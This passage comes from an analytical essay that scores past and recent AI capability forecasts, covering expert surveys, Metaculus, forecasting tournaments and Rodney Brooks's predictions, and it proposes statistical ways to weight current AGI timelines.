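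The first two rows are rough measurements. The RAND figure is based on eleven events and an average ratio between 50% and 90% dates, and Muehlhauser inferred how confident Kahn and Wiener were. Both rows also come from American forecasters of the 1960s, who shared high hopes for nuclear power and space travel, so the rows may be closer to one piece of evidence than two.

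## How have AI forecasts made since 2016 scored?

People who scored the 1960s forecasts had to infer how confident the forecasters had been. Since 2016, several groups have asked AI researchers and experienced forecasters for probabilities, and enough of those questions now have answers to score the forecasts.

Katja Grace ran the first large survey of this kind in 2016 and received answers from 352 AI researchers. She asked about AGI and about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high school history essay. For each of the 32, the researchers estimated the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-equipped labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

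In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) compared the survey's median answers with what labs had publicly achieved by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He subtracted a year because of the definition of "feasible", so he tested the forecasts for the first 5.5 years. He judged that labs had reached ten of the 32 milestones, and estimated that the surveyed researchers had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.19. It would have been 0.26 or 0.27 if they had put every date 1.5 times further away or 1.5 times closer, so their dates did not seem systematically too early or too late.

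Readers challenged some of the verdicts, and Levermore changed two. He decided that AI had not beaten the best StarCraft players but could explain its moves in a computer game. In the corrected version from Rethink Priorities, the research organisation where he worked, the score is 0.21, compared with 0.26 for later dates and 0.29 for earlier ones.

Levermore acknowledged that his method was rough. For each milestone, he used the probability attached to the last of its three dates that had passed, instead of drawing a probability curve through all three. A milestone with a 10% chance at three years and a 50% chance at ten therefore counted as 10% at 5.5 years, though the researchers would presumably have given a higher probability.

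This rule gives one milestone a 90% chance, seven a 50% chance and the other 24 a 10% chance. A 50% forecast adds 0.25 whether or not the milestone is reached, so the StarCraft verdict made no difference, and the change from 0.19 to 0.21 came entirely from the milestone about explaining moves. About 70% of the total penalty comes from six milestones that labs reached despite a 10% forecast, including transcribing speech and writing simple Python programs. Most of the penalty therefore came from dates that were too late, although the rounding exaggerates these errors.

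The evidence that the dates were not generally too early or too late is also weaker than Levermore's figures suggest. Applying his rounding rule to the published dates gives the same score of 0.21, but the score rises only to about 0.24 if every date is made 1.5 times later and 0.25 if it is made 1.5 times sooner. Someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance, the share that labs had reached, would also have scored 0.21. Nobody knew that share in advance, but the matching score suggests that the researchers were better at guessing how many milestones labs would reach than which ones.

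### The same survey after ten years

By the end of 2026, 28 of the 32 milestones have reached their 50% dates. At the ten-year mark, Levermore's rule gives 19 milestones a 50% chance. Each of these again adds 0.25 whether or not it was met, so only the outcomes of the other 13 affect the score.

| Chance of being feasible by 2026 | Milestones | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | grouping unfamiliar objects, sorting long lists, answering factual questions, poker | reached by February 2023 |
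| 90% | phone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, Atari games after 20 minutes of training, folding laundry | not reached by February 2023, disputable since |
| 10% or less | proving theorems fit for top journals, matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | reached |
| 10% | writing a best-selling novel, deciphering an unknown language | assumed not reached |

The researchers gave AI a 50% chance of reaching the two mathematical milestones by 2066 and 2051, respectively. AI systems have since proved results such as the Unique Games Conjecture. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek announced that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best student had scored 90.

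The Brier score for 2026 is 0.33 if labs have still reached none of the five milestones in the second row, and 0.20 if they have reached all five. The researchers beat the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every milestone a 50% chance only if labs have reached at least four. Phone banking is probably the easiest of the five to defend as reached, but it alone would lower the score only to 0.30. These figures are provisional because anything a lab achieves by mid-2027 counts as feasible in mid-2026.

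The researchers may still be about right on the total number of milestones met, even though they predicted the mathematical ones decades too late and StarCraft years too early. Their forecasts imply roughly 18 successes by 2026. Levermore's ten, the school essay and the two mathematical milestones make 13, and a reasonable grader could find five more among tasks such as translating and reading aloud.

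### How later surveys moved the dates

Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with the same wording and mostly new respondents. The writer Scott Alexander compared the two rounds in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). By his grading, the 2016 researchers predicted six milestones too early and six too late. The 2022 researchers predicted nine too late and none too early. For each of eight of those nine, their forecasts implied less than a 10% chance of it arriving as soon as it did.

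AI had already reached some of the nine milestones before the 2022 survey. It beat poker champions in 2019, for example, but the median forecast for that was 2027. Respondents may have assumed that they had misunderstood these questions. But ChatGPT reached five of the other milestones about three months after the survey closed, and respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years.

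Alexander suspects that, whatever year it is, people predict that something will happen in a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as six for something hard but not hopeless. If so, the 2016 researchers looked accurate partly because progress happened to match their habitual answers. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical milestone's predicted date moved three years later. That is about halfway between no change, as expected if researchers kept to the same date, and six years, as expected if they always gave the same number of years.

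The largest changes were instead to earlier dates, and these look better now than they could have in 2023. The 2022 researchers moved the forecast for the Putnam contest from 2051 to 2027, which was about two years too late instead of 26. They moved the forecast for the journal theorems from 2066 to 2037, which was still about 11 years too late.

The surveys' dates for AGI depend heavily on the wording of the question. In 2016 the median forecast for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. For machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply, it was 2138, although Grace regarded the two questions as nearly the same. The first date hardly changed in the 2022 survey, but in the 2023 survey it fell to 2047 and the second fell to 2116.

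The wording of the question also affects forecasts for the milestones, and so their scores. When Grace asked for the date by which AI had a 50% chance of writing a top-forty song, the median answer was ten years. When she asked for the chance within ten years, the median was 27.5%. The first answer scores 0.25 whether or not AI has written one by then. The second scores about 0.08 if it hasn't and 0.53 if it has.

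### Metaculus

Metaculus reviewed its own record on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. The typical forecast of its users had a Brier score of 0.207, and a version that gave more weight to people with good records had 0.182. Critics who called the results close to chance had used a smaller set of questions with a score of 0.237. Metaculus replied with a simulation in which perfectly calibrated users still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, because many of the questions could have gone either way.

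The users did better on 88 questions with numerical answers. Their continuous ranked probability score was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over all the allowed answers. An even spread is easy to beat when the allowed answers cover a wide span, and beating it is only weak evidence that the users' ranges were wide enough.

An older check, *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, did test the width of the ranges. It found that only two of 16 numerical questions had answers inside the middle half of the forecast. Well-calibrated forecasts would average eight, and would get two or fewer about one time in 480 if the questions were independent. Both hits were about how many research papers people would publish on a topic, which is easier to extrapolate than most things. This is consistent with the newer result, since a range can be much too narrow and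 still lie closer to the answer than an even spread would.

Metaculus's date for AGI can't be scored yet, but it has moved a lot. On the easier of its two main questions, the date started at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, rose again, and fell sharply in April 2022. Alexander was unimpressed that users cut about 20 years, put 15 back without much reason, and then cut even more. If their 2023 date is right, their date from three years earlier was 25 years off.

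### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts on the subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by 2025.

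Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability they gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
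| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Language models improved faster than expected at all of these things together, so the four outcomes are far from independent and count as little more than one large surprise.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

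Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend formula. The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views about risks over the rest of the century, so good short-term scores don't yet show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

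### First results from an expert panel

The institute now surveys a standing group every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, aims to track what experts and the public believe about AI's capabilities and effects. Very few of its forecasts have come due, but two have early results.

The first was about the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered questions about AI in science, including how likely AI was to solve one of these problems or substantially help solve it. AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* gives the answers as 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. The 20% forecast scores 0.64.

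The second was about how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April, when the record was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

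In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the experts gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. These dates are conditional, like I. J. Good's, so the overall chance of agreement by 2050 is about 40% (80% of 50%). They are also forecasts of what the panel will believe. The institute corrected its first report, *Introducing LEAP*, after a reader pointed out that it had confused forecasts of the panel's opinion with forecasts of the event itself.

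### One year ahead

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey of 421 people taken around the start of 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, so this group was unusually optimistic about AI.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
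| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security challenges | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

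The benchmark forecasts were good, and two were almost exact. The revenue forecast was about half the true figure. Part of that error came from an outdated starting number, but Epoch AI calculates that a better one would have raised the forecast to at most about $19 billion. These enthusiasts underestimated how quickly spending on AI would grow, and they expected the public to worry about AI more than it did.

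*2025 in AI predictions* grades a different sample and, unlike the previous source, finds that most of the public predictions about 2025 overestimated AI progress. The post notes a selection effect, since people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make a noteworthy prediction about the next year. A survey that asked everyone the same questions is less prone to this bias, although its respondents were also volunteers.

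Epoch AI compares medians, so its results don't show whether each person's range was wide enough. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the security researcher Nicholas Carlini set up a test of this by asking readers for 90% ranges on questions about AI. He had noticed that many people were very confident in their opinions about AI's future and would have been just as confident five years earlier.

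### Rodney Brooks's limits

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded it every year since. He gave time limits instead of probabilities. "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2031" means by that year, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, which he defines as not before 2050. Five of his main predictions have both a NET year and a BY year, which together form a range.

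| Prediction | Range | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" | 2023–2027 | 2023, according to Brooks |
| People launched into orbit on an American rocket again | 2019–2021 | 2020 |
| Suborbital passenger flights more than once a week | 2022–2026 | not yet |
| A major city closes a large area to human drivers | 2027–2031 | not yet |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030–2040 | not yet |

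Brooks grades himself right on two of his three ranges that have closed or are about to close. The first is disputable. He counts large language models as the next big thing beyond deep learning that he predicted, but they are deep learning systems. ChatGPT also came out in November 2022, a month before his range began, though he argues that it did not become the big thing until 2023 and admits he was lucky with the date.

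Most of Brooks's other predictions give only a NET ("no earlier than") year. They fail only if something happens before that year, so a forecaster who wrote "not before 2100" beside every item would be right about everything that took that long. Their merit depends on how they compare with what others were saying at the time. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists twenty predictions about self-driving cars that industry executives had made by 2017. The dates for eighteen of them have passed, and by Brooks's grading none of those has come true.

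That grading depends on what "driverless" means. Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He does not count his prediction as a miss, because remote staff sometimes tell the cars what to do, and he says everyone in 2018 understood self-driving to mean no human help. His other reason is that the cars are still more limited than human drivers in where they will stop.

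A passenger in a car with nobody in the front seats would probably mark the prediction wrong. Brooks (2026) also uses a looser definition in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, where he accepts cars with remote helpers when grading his claim that 50 big cities would not have such taxis before 2028. This makes that claim easier to refute, though it still looks safe, since Waymo was aiming for ten cities in 2026. But a scorer should apply one definition to both predictions, and under the looser one he has a clear miss.

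His record on robots is less open to dispute, and he was too optimistic about them. He gave 2025 as the earliest date for a laboratory robot that could carry a parcel from a van to inside a front door, and 2028 for a robot that could help old people wash and get out of bed. No lab has convincingly demonstrated the first, and he now expects the second to take far longer. Both dates remain technically correct because he predicted only that the robots would not arrive sooner. Overall, he concludes that he was slightly too optimistic, although many readers in 2018 thought he was very pessimistic.

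### Biological anchors

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra used the brain to estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AI with human abilities. Her "biological anchors" model then projected when falling prices and growing budgets would make that much computing affordable. The median date was 2052. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040, partly because language models had impressed her and partly because she had corrected some inputs, such as the price of computing.

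In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander thinks the Bio Anchors model was right that AI would improve as companies used more computing power, and that most of its critics were wrong. But he writes that an AGI date around the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", and says the debate is now between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that this assessment is too generous. The hard part was estimating how much computing AGI would need, and the reply says Cotra got that seriously wrong. The final date depends on that estimate, so getting the rest right is less of an achievement.

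Neither verdict is a score, because AGI has not arrived under the stricter definitions. Alexander is comparing Cotra's date with newer forecasts, which may also be wrong. A median of 2052 also leaves a 50% chance of an earlier date. If AGI came in 2035, the model's median would have been too late, but whether the model was badly wrong would depend on how much probability it had given to the years before then.

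Cotra has since made forecasts that she could check much sooner. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that her 14 January forecasts of AI's software skills in 2026 already felt "much too conservative" a month later. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports a similar experience. Its author gave little weight to two new coding models beating expectations, since some models are bound to, but the next ones beat expectations that the author had already raised.

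### Which way the errors went

The clearest errors since 2016 fall into two groups.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey: theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2026 | 40 years too late |
| 2016 survey: Putnam contest | 2051 | 2025 | 26 years too late |
| 2022 survey: tasks that ChatGPT managed | 4 to 10 years | 3 months | too late |
| 2022 tournament: Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2–9% chance | happened | too late |
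| LEAP: a Millennium Prize problem by 2030 | 20% chance | 2026 | too late |
| 2016 survey: beating the best StarCraft players | 2021 | not by February 2023 | too early |
| 2016 survey: folding laundry | about 2022 | not by February 2023 | too early |
| Executives: various kinds of self-driving car | by 2025 | none, by Brooks's grading | too early |
| Brooks: robot that delivers indoors, in a laboratory | from 2025 | not yet | too early |

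Forecasters mostly gave dates that were too late for mathematics and written language, and too early for robots, cars and some video games. Brooks argues that some of these errors arise because research ideas, publicity and large-scale deployment each move at their own speed, and people wrongly assume that a fast-moving idea means a fast-moving product. The AI companies' revenue is a large exception, since it grew much faster than even optimists expected. Selling software that people can use through a website may be easier than putting machines on roads and in homes.

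The AI pioneers' closed ranges all ended too soon, whereas the errors about mathematics and language were in the opposite direction, partly because the questions were different. The pioneers were predicting a single event that has not happened, so their dates can so far be wrong only by being too early. The recent forecasts are about many smaller events, which can also happen earlier than predicted.

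The sizes of the recent errors are lopsided for a similar reason. By 2026, a forecast from 2016 can have proved at most about ten years too early, because only ten years have passed, but it can already have proved 40 years too late. The large errors in the table therefore don't show that forecasters miss by more when they predict too late a date. If laundry-folding robots take until 2060, the 2016 researchers' forecast for laundry will have been too early by nearly as much as their forecast for theorems was too late.

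## How much weight should a current AGI date range get?

As of late 2026, forecast dates for AGI run from "already" to the second half of the century, partly because forecasters define AGI differently. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes the company has reached AGI, though he called it a "gray, fuzzy thing" and left users to decide whether the new model qualifies. If he is right, a range that starts in 2027 is too late. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) concludes that "AGI" has become a marketing term.

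Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In October 2026 he expected AGI in two to three years, or around 2028 or 2029, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. In June he had said three to five years, with an error of no more than one year, according to the Chinese news site The Paper. If we ignore that margin, the two ranges overlap by only about four months, in 2029.

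AI companies have found that models improve steadily with more computing power. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that if this continues for a year or two, the result is likely to be "powerful AI", which he also describes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He wrote this in June 2026, so his range is mid-2027 to mid-2028. In January 2025 he gave two to three years, or early 2027 to early 2028, for AI that is better than almost everyone at almost everything. If he meant the same thing both times, his range moved about five months later in 17 months.

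The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). This range seems to be the spread between the authors' answers rather than a credible interval. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development.

AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* combines predictions from Metaculus and from Manifold, a site where people bet play money. Its figures are rough. In June 2026 it showed an 80% chance of AGI before 2039 but a 78% chance before 2040, which can't both be right if they refer to the same event.

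| Forecast | Event | Dates | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, October 2026 | all human cognitive abilities | late 2028 to late 2029 | none |
| Amodei, June 2026 | "powerful AI", if scaling continues to work | mid-2027 to mid-2028 | "likely" |
| Kurzweil's bet, 2002 | a computer passes a long Turing test | by 2029 | none |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work, if nobody slows it down | before 2028 | 35–65% |
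| AI Digest, June 2026 | AGI | before 2028, 2030 and 2035 | 32%, 55% and 72% |
| LEAP experts, April 2026 | most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if that happens before 2100 | 2039 to 2065 | 50% |
| Grace's survey of AI researchers, 2023 | machines do every task better and more cheaply | by 2027 and 2047 | 10% and 50% |

The company heads give the narrowest ranges and no numerical probabilities, so scoring their predictions will involve the same guesswork as scoring Vinge's. To see how the historical record affects the weight such a forecast should get, suppose someone gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving between 2027 and 2032. This is more confident than AI Digest's figures, which imply a roughly 64% chance by the end of 2032.

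### The argument from past failure

A common argument for giving these dates little weight is that experts have been predicting human-level machines since the 1950s, and every prediction that has come due has failed. Today's experts, on this view, are insiders excited by recent progress, as the earlier ones were. Muehlhauser looked into the history of AI forecasting partly because he kept encountering this argument.

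History gives some support to scepticism about current AGI date ranges. Many early researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have reached the core of human intellect, but when computers mastered chess, they still couldn't do most other things. A sceptic can say that people now draw the same conclusion from success in mathematics and programming. The computer scientist Danny Hillis arrived at MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 and found it in "explosive growth". A few years later, he recalled, the methods behind the simple demonstrations didn't seem to work on larger problems.

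Some recent predictions have failed too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent public predictions and has settled five, with one hit and four misses. The misses include Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that AI produced most of the code at major AI companies, so his forecast may have been off by months rather than decades. The site selects the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

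The number of failed forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because until AGI arrives, every range that has ended will be a miss. A sceptic can avoid this problem by grouping old forecasts by how long a wait they predicted. Everyone who said before 2006 that AGI was at most twenty years away was wrong, at least by the stricter definitions, and those forecasts could have turned out to be right.

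But whether those forecasts were right depends on a single date, the year AGI arrives. Suppose that is 2030. Someone who had said "within twenty years" every year since 1956 would have been wrong 54 times in a row and then right 20 times. We should therefore expect an unbroken run of failures shortly before AGI as well as long before it. The run does show that a confident "within twenty years" is poor evidence by itself, since people said it when it was false.

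The record of failed predictions is also weaker evidence than its size suggests, because many of the predictions came from the same person or group. I. J. Good made four of the early forecasts, and about 70% of the larger collection came from three groups, one of them a close-knit circle of futurists.

The same objection applies to current forecasts, though. Counting the new dates from Lifland and colleagues and Ajeya Cotra's extrapolation as separate confirmations would repeat the mistake of counting Good four times, because the two are not independent. Lifland and colleagues call a METR report the single biggest influence on their dates. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on that report, discusses it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and thanks Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo for their comments. Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration compounds,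 a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

### Do measured trends make a difference?

Defenders of current forecasts can argue that the forecasts rest on measurements of what AI systems do, which Good and Minsky did not have. The best example is the report behind the November forecasts. A METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

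If this is right, AI is now speeding up its own progress, as Good predicted in 1959. However, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

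A sceptic can add that earlier forecasters also had measured trends to work from. Vinge based his thirty years largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. That trend continued, but forecasters couldn't tell from it how much computing power AGI needed. Current trends are more directly relevant to AGI because they track tasks instead of chips, but forecasters still have to guess how far a trend must go to reach AGI.

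A model that the AI Futures Project published in August shows how much depends on such guesses. It forecasts when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI coding tools. The simplest version takes the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtracts one, and assumes the result doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2, a doubling every five months, and a speed-up of 20 when that point is reached. The result then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

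Kokotajlo also thought the present speed-up could be as low as about 1.04, the bottom of the range in a METR study. In that case the quantity starts at 0.04 and needs 8.9 doublings, which moves the date to spring 2030. With the same doubling time and goal, the lower starting value lengthens the wait from under two years to nearly four.

The group also extended trends in company revenue and in the length of tasks AI can complete. All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence. But the same people chose the inputs for each method, and they acknowledge they may have subconsciously favoured ones that confirmed their existing views. They also say it is unclear what task length would be enough, or whether any finite length would be.

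These are good reasons to distrust a precise date, but today's forecasters have more evidence than Good had. In 1959 no machine could do even a small part of the work in question. By 2026, AI agents matched a professional on about 41% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A forecaster now has several years of results to help judge when AI will be able to do the remaining tasks.

### Recent errors in both directions

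Another reply to the argument from failure is that recent forecasts of AI's abilities in mathematics and language have often been too low. If experts now tend to underestimate AI, moving their AGI dates later would make the error worse.

In August, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November. Lifland and colleagues then read METR's report as implying a factor of 1.7. If METR's lower estimate of the overall acceleration is more accurate, the surprise was much smaller.

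Before that, the same group had been wrong in the other direction. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described in detail how superhuman AI could arrive in 2027, the year they considered most likely, although their median dates were later. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the story's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. In November the group calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the story.

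The group has changed its dates as new evidence came in. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August he gave an even chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029, but by November all the authors expected this in 2027. Revising a bad forecast is better than defending it, but if new evidence can move a median date by a year or more in three months, a range only a year or two wide is probably too narrow.

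Sceptics also have a good answer to the evidence that forecasters have been too cautious. A strict definition of AGI requires machines to have every ability on a list, so AGI arrives only when they acquire the last one. Suppose the list is mathematics, programming and household work. Even if machines master mathematics 40 years earlier than forecast, AGI still has to wait for household work, and forecasters have been too optimistic about robots. Excessive caution about the easier abilities therefore doesn't show that the dates forecast for AGI are too late. This answer is weaker for definitions that cover only work done on a computer, which don't require robots.

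The record of past predictions gives no clear reason to make every AGI date earlier or every one later, but it does give better reason to doubt the probabilities attached to those dates.

### Mixing a forecast with a broader one

One way to apply that doubt is to average the stated forecast with a much less specific one. If the forecaster gives a range probability s, a broad forecast gives it probability b, and the reader gives the forecaster weight w, the combined probability is

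w × s + (1 − w) × b

The weight can be read as the reader's confidence that the forecaster's method works. The forecaster gives the range of 2027 to 2032 a probability (s) of 80%. Suppose the broad forecast gives it 20%. With equal weights, the combined probability is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 50%. The other 50% falls after 2032 or on "never", compared with 20% in the forecaster's original forecast.

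If 80% ranges have contained the truth half the time, equal weights are about right, because averaging the range's 80% with the broad forecast's 20% gives 50%. The measured records also allow other weights. Most of these records are for claims above 80%, so the table scales each hit rate down in proportion to match a claim of 80%. For example, RAND's panels were right 55% of the time when they claimed 90%, which scales to 49% for a claim of 80%. The last column gives the weight on the range that produces the scaled rate when the broad forecast gives 20%.

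| Record used as a guide | Claimed | Actual | Chance of AGI in 2027–2032 | Weight on the stated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock's political forecasters | about the same as actual | about the same as claimed | 80% | 100% |
| RAND panels | 90% | 55% | 49% | 48% |
| Alpert and Raiffa's students | 98% | 58% | 47% | 46% |
| Kahn and Wiener | over 83% | about 45% | 43% | 39% |
| Yaniv and Foster's students | 95% | 43% | 36% | 27% |

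The records of RAND's panels and of Kahn and Wiener, the closest parallels to AGI forecasts, suggest giving the range a little under even odds. Scaling in proportion is crude and both records are rough, so the difference between 43% and 49% is too small to matter, unlike the difference between either figure and 80%.

The broad forecast also needs a source, such as Grace's 2023 survey, which gave 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, or about 2% a year if the probability grows evenly in between. That rate puts about 12% in the six years from 2027 to 2032 and lowers the equal-weight result from 50% to 46%. The result would still be 40% if the broad forecast put nothing in those years. Most of the result comes from the weight on the forecaster, so a critic should focus on that weight.

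Some forecasters already discount their own models in this way. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project thought the August model was overconfident, so he lowered its 70% chance of fully automated coding by January 2030 to 60%. This is the same as averaging the model with a broader forecast that puts the chance at 20%, with the model getting 80% of the weight. The records of RAND's panels and of Kahn and Wiener would justify a much larger discount.

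The weights should change as the years pass. Suppose the reader starts with equal weights, each forecast spreads its probability evenly over the six years, and AGI has not arrived by the end of 2029. That outcome had a 60% chance under the stated forecast and a 90% chance under the broad one, so the weight on the stated forecast falls from 50% to 40%. The chance of AGI in the remaining three years is then one in three, compared with two in three for a reader who had trusted the stated forecast completely.

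### Starting from the years of failure

The other way to use the record is to set aside today's forecasts and estimate the chance of AGI from the number of years that have passed without it. Laplace's rule of succession says that if something has failed n times in a row, the next attempt has a 1 in (n + 2) chance of success. Counting each year from 1956 to 2026 as an attempt gives 71 failures, so the chance of AGI in 2027 would be 1 in 73, or 1.4%.

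Laplace's rule has an absurd starting point, because it would have given AGI a 50% chance in 1956. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines*, replaces that 50% with a more sensible first-year probability, p. After n years of failure, the chance for the next year is

1 / (1/p + n)

and the chance of success at some point in the next m years is

m / (1/p − 1 + n + m)

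Davidson chose p by looking at comparable cases, such as how often ambitious research goals succeed and how often technologies transform society. His central value was 1 in 300, and he considered values from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. He called these priors "semi-informative" because he based them on these comparisons and left out evidence about how close AI researchers are to AGI. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

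When Davidson counted only calendar years, the central value gave about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. He also tried versions that counted growth in research effort or computing power instead, which gave higher figures because both were growing quickly. His overall central estimate was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

The table updates the calendar-year version to the end of 2026.

| First-year probability | Chance of AGI in 2027 | Chance in 2027–2032 |
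|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 7.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.6% |

With Davidson's central value, 71 years of failure lower the yearly chance of AGI only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 371, mainly because the first-year probability was already small. Those years are strong evidence against AGI in the next six only if one thought at the start that it was quite likely to arrive early in that period.

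The weakest input now is the assumption that every calendar year counts as one equal attempt. If research is moving twice as fast as before, as METR estimates for Anthropic, each coming year might count as two. The central estimate for 2027 to 2032 would then rise from 1.6% to 3.1%. Even counting each year as ten would raise it only to 14%.

The formula also leaves out everything AI systems have achieved. With the central value, it gives AGI an even chance by about 2396, and it would give the same date if the best AI in 2026 were a chess program. The 1.6% is therefore a starting point, to be adjusted for the evidence. To raise it to 50%, the current state of AI would have to be about 62 times as likely if AGI is less than six years away as if it is not. With a first-year probability of 1 in 100 instead of the central value, a factor of 28 would be enough.

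Such strong evidence is possible. In most of the futures that the formula allows, AGI is centuries away, and few of those futures would already have machines that prove famous theorems and match professionals on two-fifths of freelance projects. But a sceptic can reply that AI might reach this level and then stall for decades on the rest, as the field did after its early demonstrations. We can use the formula to identify exactly where the two sides disagree, but not to determine who is right.

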